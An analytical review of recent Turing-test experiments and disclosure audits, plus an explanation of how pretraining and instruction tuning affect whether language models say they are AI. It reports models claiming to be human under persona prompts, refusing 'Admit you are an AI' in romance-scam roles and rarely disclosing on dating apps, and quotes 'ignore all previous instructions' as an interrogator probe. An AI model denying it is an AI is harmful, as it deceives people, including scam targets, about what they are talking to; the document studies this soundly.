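The language models that have done best in Turing tests were ordered to hide that they were machines. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full results of an experiment first reported in a March 2025 preprint, and adds a longer test with a newer model. The results show how well a machine can do when it obeys the setter, and allow a rough estimate of how much worse it would do if it also obeyed the interrogator.

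### Four systems and 1,023 games

Jones and Bergen recruited 284 people, 126 of them psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 Prolific workers. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had five minutes with two side-by-side chats and could type up to 300 characters at a time. The median conversation contained eight messages, so an interrogator typically sent each witness about four.

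The machine witness was one of four systems: OpenAI's GPT-4.5, its older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, or ELIZA. The three language models received a short prompt with the rules of the game, some recent news, and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt, with instructions to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. The software delayed every machine's messages according to their length.

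The win rates were as follows.

| Machine witness | Students | Prolific workers | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When the models had the persona prompt, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person nearly three times in four, and could not reliably tell LLaMa from a person. They could usually spot ELIZA, so they weren't guessing. With only the short prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

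The two groups differed enough to change which models passed. Among Prolific workers, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met the formal standard even without a persona, because their short-prompt scores of 42% and 47% were not significantly below 50%. Among students, both clearly failed with the same prompt.

A machine can score above 50%, which means interrogators choose it over the human witness more often than not. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and an AI. Some chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. A machine can therefore beat the human witness by being less like the interrogator's idea of an AI.

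### Passing by following instructions

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%. Both prompts gave the model the same goal, but the persona prompt added instructions on how to reach it. Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can seem human but are less able to work out for themselves how to do so. Jones and Bergen also point out that a language model with no prompt would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting to being an AI system.

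These models passed the test by obeying instructions. GPT-4.5 did what the test setter told it to do, including using slang. It is therefore hard to treat a pass as a sign that a machine has stopped taking orders.

The result doesn't refute the argument about unconditional obedience, though, because the models could win only by keeping up the pretence when an interrogator wanted the truth. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones told UC San Diego. Ranked obedience, in which a model obeys some people over others, would produce this behaviour, but a model could win most of its games without ranking anyone if few interrogators gave it a conflicting order.

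A model can also refuse the test setter's instructions. *When machines judge humanness*, a study from Université Paris Cité, used seven language models as both hidden witnesses and interrogators. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet at first refused to impersonate a human, but agreed once the researchers explained that this was part of a study. This change suggests that the refusal was more than a stock reply, although Claude had no way to check the explanation.

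### Longer games and newer models

Five minutes is not long to find out who someone is, and a machine that can manage four replies might fall apart after twenty.

Jones and Bergen tested this with 205 more Prolific workers, who played 396 fifteen-minute games that nobody could end early. The median conversation had 22 messages, almost three times as many as before. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Both language models passed. GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%.

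The extra time may still have helped the interrogators a little. LLaMa's win rate fell nine points from the 65% it had reached in five-minute games against Prolific workers, and ELIZA's fell by about ten. A drop the size of LLaMa's could easily be chance. GPT-5's 59% is well below GPT-4.5's 76% against Prolific workers, but the model and the game length both changed, so we can't tell which was responsible.

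Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit. In May 2026, 36 people played a three-party game in Finnish against ChatGPT 5.2, and the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers had predicted that the machine would fail, because models learn from far less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs a good deal from formal Finnish. The judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, so the machine passed.

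Although these games were long, the median judge asked only five questions, about as many as Jones and Bergen's interrogators asked in five minutes. Thirty-six games are also too few to establish much. Even if the judges had been right 23 times and wrong 13 times, the result would not have differed significantly from chance. The Finnish judges also never faced a weak machine like ELIZA, so we can be less sure that they could have spotted one.

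Older models had done much worse. Jones and Bergen cite earlier three-party tests in which interrogators picked out the machine more than 90% of the time. One of these had no time limit, and all but one of its participants identified the machine. The models, prompts and participants all differed from those in the later tests, so test length alone can't explain the contrast. Even a very short game can be hard for a machine. *Who are you?* (2026) reports on an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model playing a character. Players paired with a model recognised it 60% of the time.

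Other experimenters have changed Turing's set-up, in which a judge questions two witnesses by text. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups where everyone was both judge and witness, and participants sometimes took models for humans. Speech seems harder for machines than text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations, and none passed.

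The company Tavus makes a stronger claim for its video model Griffin, that 48% of the people who spoke to it live believed they were talking to a real person. The Bulgarian news report *Половината хора решиха, че говорят с човек* gives this figure, which is the company's own. The participants also seem to have judged a single speaker, and if so, 48% isn't comparable with a win rate in a three-party game.

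### What the interrogators tried

Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly chatted casually with the witness. In 61% of games they made small talk about the witness's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences (a game could involve several strategies). Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing imagined. In 19%, the interrogator asked in some form whether the witness was human.

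The popular strategies were not especially effective, and asking about the weather or human experiences was among the worst. Jones and Bergen suspect this is because models were trained on so much writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face that they can easily produce more of it.

Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters or invented words, or gave a command like "ignore all previous instructions", though they rarely did either.

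The command works differently from an order to tell the truth. A language model receives the setter's prompt and the interrogator's messages together, as text. Even if it has been trained to rank them, a message that claims to cancel the prompt can sometimes make it follow the prompt less closely. It then stops playing its character and starts to sound like a helpful chatbot. A person who receives the same message may be puzzled or joke about it, but even if she forgets what the experimenter told her, she will still sound like a person because she wasn't playing a character.

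So the command can expose an obedient machine even if neither witness admits anything. It could work on a machine that has no correct information about itself, because the interrogator can judge how the witness writes without believing what it writes. It can't expose a machine that reliably puts the setter first, because that machine will react much as a puzzled human would.

Jones and Bergen caution that the commands may have worked because they pushed the models into unfamiliar territory, or that the people who thought of using them may have been good interrogators anyway. Nonsense also worked, even though random letters aren't an order and nobody can obey them. If they were about as useful as a command to discard instructions, perhaps the strangeness of the messages exposed the models, and obedience had little to do with it. To find out, an experimenter would have to assign the commands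 to interrogators at random and then check whether the models obeyed.

Prolific workers were more likely than students to try nearly the opposite test, asking the witness to say something taboo. Companies usually train their models to decline such requests, so a refusal might suggest that the witness was a machine. It isn't clear that this test helped. Students were better interrogators than Prolific workers with every strategy but one, which suggests that the choice of strategy doesn't explain most of the difference between the groups.

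In the Finnish test, too, judges did best when they treated the witness as a possible machine and probed the known abilities and limits of language models. Segersven and Henttonen scored each strategy from −1 (every judgement wrong) to 1 (every judgement right). Technical probing scored 0.29, though judges used it in only 24 of 178 question rounds and its advantage fell just short of statistical significance. Judging by language scored −0.35, worse than chance. Judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but ChatGPT also wrote that way.

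### If GPT-4.5 had confessed

Suppose that GPT-4.5 had admitted to being a machine whenever an interrogator asked, and had otherwise kept its 73% win rate. If *q* is the share of games in which the interrogator asks, then:

win rate = 0.73 × (1 − *q*)

With *q* at 0.19, the machine wins about 59% of its games. That is still a comfortable pass. It falls below 50% only when more than about 32% of interrogators ask, and below the 30% implied by Turing's forecast when more than about 59% ask. (Over the 254 games that GPT-4.5 played with the persona prompt, a score of about 45% would not be significantly below 50%, so the share of interrogators who ask could rise to nearly 40%.)

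LLaMa, a weaker imitator, won 56% of its games with the same prompt. If it confessed whenever asked, it would win about 45% with 19% of interrogators asking, and it would fall below 50% once more than about 11% asked.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The 19% figure comes from all the games together, and the formula treats it as the rate for games against GPT-4.5.
- Every interrogator who asks puts the question to the machine, and the machine treats it as an order to tell the truth.
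- A confession always loses the game. Some interrogators took ELIZA's rudeness as a sign that it was human, so a few might take a confession for a joke, which would help the machine.
- The machine wins 73% of the games in which nobody asks. In the experiment, 73% was its average over all its games, including those in which somebody did ask. If direct questions tended to come from the better interrogators, the machine would do somewhat better than 73% against the rest.

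The most doubtful assumption is that people would keep asking "are you human?" at the same rate. Jones and Bergen's participants received no feedback between rounds, but the answer "no, I'm an AI" would give them some. Someone who gets that answer will probably ask again in the next game.

Suppose also that each interrogator plays four games, all against machines that confess when asked but are otherwise as good as GPT-4.5. In each game, 19% of the interrogators who have never asked do so for the first time, and those who have asked before always ask again. The share who ask is then 19% in the first game, 34% in the second, 47% in the third and 57% in the fourth, or 39% on average. The machines' win rate falls to about 44% over the four games, and to 31% in the fourth.

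An interrogator who knows from the start that the machine obeys will always ask, so *q* is 1 and the machine never wins. The 59% figure holds only while interrogators don't know that the machine obeys.

### Untrained interrogators

Jones and Bergen accept that experts might have done better than their interrogators, who had no special training. They suggest recruiting specialists in AI or psychology, offering rewards, and letting people practise with feedback.

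Their own survey gives the objection only limited support. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots was associated with more accurate judgements in any of the three groups. Students did better than Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus slang and places to have lunch, but they still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human 69% of the time.

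There is also some evidence that interrogators made little use of their ability to choose questions. In a separate study, Jones gave people transcripts of finished Turing tests, and they judged about as accurately as the original interrogators. Someone reading a transcript can't give the witness an order, so if live interrogators do no better than readers, they probably give few orders that reveal anything.

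Replacing human judges with machines doesn't seem to help. In the Paris study, each model could ask up to ten questions and knew that the witnesses might lie. According to Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), the models recognised only three of the 49 machine witnesses given a short instruction to act human, and none of the 49 given a detailed persona. They also accepted 123 of 140 humans as human, so they tended to judge almost every witness human. The models date from around the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

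Against a machine that obeys every human, expertise would hardly matter, because an interrogator who knew that it obeyed would need no other skill.

### Who deserves the credit for the persona prompt

Another objection is that the people who wrote GPT-4.5's prompt deserve part of the credit for its success. They had worked out that an introverted young person who types in slang would be convincing. They had also tried five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and chosen the combinations that did best.

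Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and that people wrote ELIZA's rules too. They add that a company could train a model to behave this way without any prompt, and that this wouldn't change the conclusion. It might change who gets the credit, because the persona would then be the designer's work instead of the setter's. But they concede that the models' failure with the short prompt matters. The models had been told they were in a Turing test and couldn't easily work out how to behave in one.

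Segersven and Henttonen tried to keep the experimenter from shaping the model's performance. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received, asked it to write a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator, and used that prompt in every game. So a model can now work out a passable character for itself, which weakens Bergen's remark about what models cannot do.

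They added one instruction of their own, that each answer should be about as long as the human's, which may have helped considerably. The human witnesses in Finland did not know how long the other witness's answers were. In the Paris study, the machines with a detailed persona averaged 39 words per answer and the humans averaged 38, and the AI interrogators never caught any of those machines.

Needing to be told how to act should count against GPT-4.5 if the test is meant to measure the model's own understanding of people, but not if it is meant to measure whether a machine can follow a setter's orders and fool an interrogator. In that case the prompt is the order, and the model succeeds by following it well. The model in Finland was following an order too, since it wrote its own part only because the researchers asked it to.

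Nobody coached the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen wonder whether they would have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. An experimenter could test this by giving the persona prompt to half of the human witnesses and comparing the two halves' win rates.

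## How training to imitate and training to obey shape what a model says it is

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, it learns to continue text, most of which people wrote, and the result is a base model. In the second, called instruction tuning, it learns to do what people ask. If someone asks the model "Are you a person?", the first stage favours "yes", because that is what a person would say, while the second usually favours "no, I'm an AI".

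### Learning to continue human text

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Training a base model means adjusting it to make this sum as large as possible over an enormous collection of text:

log *p*(*w*₁) + log *p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) + log *p*(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) + …

The third term, for example, is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the third token given the first two. The sum is large when the model assigned high probabilities to the tokens the writers used.

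Suppose a model's training text contains 100 conversations in which someone asks "Are you a person?", and the answer is "yes" in 98 and a joking "no" in two. If the model gives "yes" a probability of *p* and "no" the rest, its average score on the answer is 0.98 log *p* + 0.02 log(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0.98. The training therefore rewards the model for giving each answer as often as people do, whether or not the answer is true of the model.

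The argument from obedience wouldn't apply to a perfect imitator of this kind. If the interrogator ordered it to say truthfully what it was, it would claim to be a machine exactly as often as a human witness would, so the interrogator could learn nothing from a confession. It would be continuing the conversation without giving the setter's or the interrogator's words any special authority, so it wouldn't be ranking the setter's order above the interrogator's.

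Real base models are harder to use than this suggests. "Are you a person?" might come from a questionnaire, where the most likely continuation is another question, or from a story in which an android is about to reply. Whoever sets up the test would have to add text before the question that makes a human reply likely, such as the beginning of a chat between two students.

The training text may also include text by chatbots. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, as the last model in its comparison not trained on text from earlier language models. A more recent base model may have been trained on many conversations in which a chatbot, asked what it is, answers "I'm an AI", and it could give that answer purely by imitation.

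### Learning to do what people ask

The classic statement that imitation and obedience are different goals comes from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They started with the base model GPT-3 and turned it into a model called InstructGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors:

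1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict those answers.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The researchers adjusted the first model by trial and error so that its answers got higher scores.

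The first step in training a model to obey is still imitation. The training objective is the same as before, but the model now learns to predict contractors' careful answers to requests, whereas GPT-3 learnt to predict whatever text was on the web.

In the second step, the reward model learns from pairs of answers. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity small:

−log σ(*r*(better) − *r*(worse)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

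Here *r* is the score, and "better" is the answer the contractor preferred. The quantity is small when the preferred answer scores much higher than the other. As a result, the difference between two scores estimates the log odds that a contractor would prefer the first answer. If nine contractors in ten would prefer "I'm an AI" to "I'm a person", the difference should be log 9, or about 2.2. (Each contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the researchers averaged over all the pairs.)

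The third step looks for the model that makes the average of this expression as large as possible:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))

In this expression, *x* is a prompt and *y* is the model's answer. π is the probability the model now gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave after the first step. The first term rewards answers that the contractors would like. The second penalizes the model for moving too far from π₀, and *β* sets the size of the penalty.

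Ouyang and colleagues then added a third term, *γ* times the model's average score at predicting GPT-3's original training text, because tuning had made the model worse at some standard language tests. Further training on the original task reversed most of the decline. InstructGPT's final objective therefore includes the base model's objective.

The second stage can reverse the result of the first. For example, ignore the *γ* term and suppose that the model can give only two answers to "Are you a person?" The best balance between reward and penalty then multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e^(*d*/*β*), where *d* is the difference between the two answers' scores. To use invented numbers, say the model starts by giving the preferred answer, "I'm an AI", one time in ten, and *d* is log 9. If *β* is 1, the odds rise ninefold, and the model gives that answer half the time. If *β* is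 0.5, they rise 81-fold, and it gives that answer nine times in ten.

None of these formulas includes a term for what the model is. If the contractors had preferred "I'm a person", the same formulas would have trained the model to say that. Instruction tuning teaches a model to say what it is only if the people who write and rank the answers want it to, or are instructed to favor answers that do.

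InstructGPT's contractors had to weigh helpfulness against truthfulness and harmlessness. When a user asked for something that might be harmful, the researchers prioritized helping the user during training. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation, and left the harder design decisions to later work. These two orders of priority could easily lead to different responses when a user asks the model to pose as a human.

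The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. So a model can be very good at predicting text and still be poor at doing what people ask. The contractors were judging how well the answers served a customer, though, not how human they sounded.

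### A chatbot trained on conversation

Blender, a research chatbot built before instruction tuning was common, gives some idea of what a model says when it has learnt mainly from human conversation. For *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, Gros, Li and Yu (2021) collected over 2,500 ways of asking whether one is talking to a machine. They then tried 100 of these questions on Blender, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant, each as the first message of a conversation.

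Blender denied being a machine 70 times and confirmed it eight times. Its other answers were evasive, confused or beside the point. Gros and colleagues had expected this, because people in ordinary conversation almost never say they aren't human, and a model trained on their conversations has few such replies to learn from.

Alexa and Google Assistant denied being machines only twice between them, but they mostly failed to understand the question or answered it with a joke. Alexa confirmed that it was a machine 15 times, 13 of them with a whimsical reply comparing itself to the aurora borealis. Google Assistant confirmed it 35 times.

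The researchers also gave Blender a written description of itself as a chatbot that knows it isn't a person, but it still sometimes answered as if it were one. It confirmed that it was a machine 43 times and denied it 28 times. In another 25 replies it did both, for example by claiming to be human and then adding that it was a chatbot.

Blender isn't quite a base model, because its makers trained it specifically for dialogue and its default version starts with two randomly chosen character descriptions. Gros and colleagues also caution that their counts don't measure how often real users would get each answer, since real users ask "Are you human?" far more often than they use the rarer phrasings. There seems to be no comparable published test of a current base model. Still, 70 denials in 100 is roughly what one would expect from a model that had learnt only to imitate people.

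Gros and colleagues also asked what people would like a machine to say. In their survey, 96 people read short exchanges with a speaker labelled as a chatbot and rated its replies from 1 to 7. "I am a chatbot" averaged 6.3 for appropriateness and 5.8 for trustworthiness, while "I am human" averaged 2.9 and 2.3. If the contractors who rank answers for instruction tuning feel the same way, the reward model will learn to give high scores to answers that identify the speaker as a machine, without anyone writing a rule about it. However, the label told the survey's readers that "I am human" was false. They might have rated the same reply differently if it had come from a character they had asked the chatbot to play.

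### Whether tuned models write less like people

Instruction tuning may also change how a model's ordinary sentences sound, which matters even if nobody asks the witness what it is. Several comparisons suggest that tuning makes text less human. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* compared models' English with people's on six dimensions of style. The base version of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 came closest to the human texts overall, and davinci-002 also did very well. One tuned model failed completely on some texts, which had nearly the same style scores.

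Programs that try to detect machine text show a similar pattern. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) used a trained classifier to tell people's replies on Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit from those of language models. The classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. It was least accurate on untuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Apertus families. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that two commercial detectors classified text from base models as human far more often than text from tuned ones.

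A detector looks for statistical regularities that an interrogator chatting for five minutes would probably miss, but it can't ask questions. Prompting can also change a tuned model's usual style. A persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without any retraining, so at least some of what makes tuned models sound like machines to people disappears when someone prompts them to write differently.

Even base models imitate people imperfectly. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared eight base models with their tuned versions, measuring how closely a reply resembles the message it answers. All sixteen models echoed the other speaker's words more than people did at the same point in the conversation.

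Whether tuning made a model echo people more in that study depended on what the researchers measured. The tuned version's reply was closer in meaning to the message in all eight pairs, but the results for shared words were split. Tuned models also shared more grammatical structure with the message they were answering. However, they shared more with unrelated messages too, apparently because their replies contained more structure to share. After the researchers adjusted for this, the base models reused grammar more.

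Tuning can also aim to make a model sound human. *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that researchers trained further for this purpose. In blind comparisons, volunteers judged these models' answers more human-like than those of the official tuned versions nearly 90% of the time. Many of the volunteers were high-school students, some with limited English, and they never compared the models with real people. But the result suggests that tuned models sound stiff largely because of the kind of answer companies have chosen to reward.

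### A tuned model in a role

A tuned model with no role to play nearly always says it is an AI. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, four questions about their knowledge and expertise, such as how they had acquired it. When the models had no instructions, or instructions that described them as AI assistants, they acknowledged being an AI in more than 99% of their answers.

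Diep then gave the same models system prompts that assigned them a human profession. Each model had 50 conversations in each role, with four questions per conversation, for a total of 19,200 answers, including those given without a profession. When the models had a profession, the share of answers in which they acknowledged being an AI fell to 36% on average. It was 60% for a financial adviser, 34% for a small business owner, 27% for a classical musician and 24% for a neurosurgeon. On the first question, models in the neurosurgeon role acknowledged being an AI in only 4% of answers. One model described its time at medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

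Diep never asked "Are you an AI?", so a model could leave out that it was an AI without denying it. The 36-point gap between the neurosurgeon and the financial adviser may also come partly from their biographies, since the neurosurgeon's prompt included 25 years of experience at top medical centres and the adviser's was more modest.

*RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses direct questions. Its researchers showed 784 people from 49 countries situations such as a chat with a bank or a match on a dating app, and asked what they would write next to find out whether they were talking to a human or an AI. They then put the 573 direct questions, in five languages, to 17 text models playing the other party. The system prompts gave each model a role but no instructions about whether to reveal what it was. Each model produced about 60,000 replies, which another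 language model graded.

The researchers estimated how often each model said that it was an AI:

| Company | Share of direct questions that led the model to disclose |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 92.3%; Claude Opus 4.6: 66.0%; Claude Sonnet 4: 51.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 85.6%; o4-mini: 28.3%; GPT-4o: 12.6% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2: 55.2% |
| Mistral | Voxtral Small: 54.1%; Mistral Large: 7.8% |
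| xAI | Grok 4: 41.3% |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B: 31.3%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 30.5%; Gemini 3 Flash: 22.7%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 12.8% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 23.4%; V3: 14.7% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B: 12.5% |

These figures don't show how often a model lied, because a reply that avoided the question also counted as a failure to disclose. Of all the replies graded, 45% disclosed that the model was an AI, 35% falsely claimed that it was human, and 20% did neither.

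How often text models disclosed that they were AI depended heavily on their role. They did so in about 72% of replies when collecting information and 61% when playing a companion, but in only 23% when the role was part of a financial scam and 17% on a dating app. The models were therefore least likely to disclose this to the people with the most reason to ask. No instruction in the prompt required this. A model seems to infer from a dating profile that the character is human and would say so, much as a base model infers from the start of a story how it will continue.

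The wording of the question explained 26% of the variation in text models' answers, more than the 18% explained by the choice of model. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI less than half the time for some wordings. People vary their wording a great deal, and only 31% of those in the survey asked directly. Others asked questions like "Are you married?", which a model in character can answer without saying whether it is human. In the social media situations, Claude Haiku 4.5 volunteered that it was an AI in 61% of its replies to such personal questions. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

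### Orders to confess and orders to hide

The same researchers took the three text models and three speech models with the highest disclosure rates and varied the instructions in the system prompt, this time in English only. When the models had no role to play, they disclosed that they were AI in 75% to 91% of conversations. When they were given a role, the rate was 52% to 78%, and it dropped further when the prompt added "Always stay in character". When the prompt added "Never say you are AI", the rate fell to between 3% and 27%.

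Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% with no role to under 5% with that one sentence. A model could follow Anthropic's rule against denying that it is an AI and still score badly by changing the subject, so the rate alone doesn't show how often the model broke the rule. But someone who asks directly and gets an evasive answer still hasn't found out what they are talking to.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of AI in romance scams, includes an experiment that resembles the interrogator's questioning in a Turing test. The researchers told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then sent each model five messages like those a suspicious person might send to an online partner. They repeated each message 20 times per model, always in a new conversation. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 trials.

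One of the five messages told the model that deceiving people with AI was unethical and ended with an order, "Admit you are an AI." The argument from obedience depends on an order close to this one, and the models disobeyed it all 60 times. If they had even a 5% chance of confessing each time, 60 refusals in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. The result is what ranked obedience predicts, though these models have newer successors that may behave differently, and Claude 3.7 had at first refused to impersonate a human in the Paris study.

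An order to be honest works much better when it comes from whoever sets up the model. In Diep's second experiment with the neurosurgeon prompt, models disclosed that they were AI in 23% of answers under the original version. Keeping the neurosurgeon role but adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised this to 67%, so the models were evidently able to identify themselves under the original prompt too.

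Two other changes to the prompt worked much less well. The instruction "Always prioritize honesty" raised disclosure only to 26%. Perhaps the models didn't treat speaking in character as dishonest, or perhaps the principle was too general to guide them in a particular case. Telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon reduced disclosure to 12%, even though the word "roleplaying" implies that the model isn't really a neurosurgeon. The word may also have suggested that the other person already knew the model was pretending.

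With the specific permission, twelve of the sixteen models improved by more than ten percentage points, but one got worse by eight, and the average stayed far below the 99% that the models had reached without a profession. The romance study and Diep's used different models and questions, so comparing them can't show exactly how much more effective an order is when it comes from the setter. An experimenter could measure this by putting the same sentence in the system prompt in half of the conversations and in the other person's message in the rest.

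### What a role changes inside the model

Research on how language models work internally partly explains why a short prompt has such a large effect. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can treat as positions in a space with many dimensions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that one direction in this space corresponds to the helpful assistant character that tuned models have by default. The further a model's activations lie in that direction, the more the model behaves like that character.

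The researchers call the model's position "somewhat fragile". Someone can push the model away from the assistant with a prompt, and some natural conversations make it drift away without anyone trying.

On this view, "I'm an AI" is the assistant character's answer. Instruction tuning makes the assistant the default, but the model can still produce other characters it learnt from human text. A persona prompt selects one of these, such as a neurosurgeon or a student who uses slang, who would naturally claim to be human. The model may have good information about itself and still not use it, because it processes "Are you a person?" as a question to the character.

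This makes it harder to apply the idea of obedience to the interrogator's order. A model would type "I'm human" whether it had ranked two orders or stayed in character, and the disclosure rates in these audits don't show which it did. OpenAI trains its models to follow the higher-ranking instruction, which supports the first explanation for those models. The dating-app results fit the second better, because the setter there gave no order to hide anything.

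### Whether the two targets conflict

For most prompts, the two kinds of training lead to the same answer. When asked "What is the capital of France?", a person says "Paris", and so does a good assistant. They lead to different answers when the truth about a machine differs from the truth about a person, most plainly for "Are you a person?" but also for "What did you have for breakfast?"

Even then, a model can meet both targets by saying that it is an AI when it has no role and that it is a person when someone has asked it to play one. The objectives for instruction tuning allow this because the reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer. Contractors who ranked replies to "Pretend to be a Victorian lighthouse keeper" would presumably mark down a reply that kept mentioning the model's training data.

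Instruction tuning can even make a model better at passing as human. A base model may sound more human, but the person setting up the test can't simply tell it to win the imitation game, or to keep its answers short and avoid showing off its arithmetic. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints like these better than GPT-3 did.

In a Turing test, the conflict comes mostly from the instructions. The person setting the test wants one answer, the interrogator wants another, and a tuned model can give either. A single sentence in the system prompt can change the answer so much that it is hard to argue training has already settled what the model will say.

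How much a prompt can change still depends on training. *RealityTest* gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 the same roles and questions, and one disclosed 13% of the time and the other 86%. The researchers suggest that OpenAI made different training decisions for the two models. Size seems to matter much less. Among Diep's sixteen models, parameter count was a poor predictor of how often a model would disclose.

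A company could go further and train a model to identify itself as an AI whatever its prompt says. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues that answering truthfully when asked directly should be part of the model's own behaviour. The model would then disclose what it is in every app, without relying on each developer to add a label. The training would need many prompts that set up a human character, and the people ranking answers would have to prefer "I'm an AI" even then. The training targets would conflict again, because a model that had thoroughly learnt to disclose could no longer imitate a person when asked whether it was an AI.

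The model would also have to break character in harmless role-play, since *Disclosure By Design* calls for the behaviour to persist in agreed fiction as well as in deception. The interruption seems minor if the user can resume the story afterwards.

Gros and colleagues suggested a way to get disclosure without changing either target. A separate program would read each incoming message, recognise the question in its many forms, and send a scripted answer in place of the model's. Their best classifier correctly labelled about 96% of the messages in their main test and about 90% of those in a harder set they collected later. They found messages in the style of a Turing test, such as "if you are human, tell me your shoe size", hard to label and marked them as ambiguous. A company that runs its own models could add such a program to all of them, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can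 leave it out.
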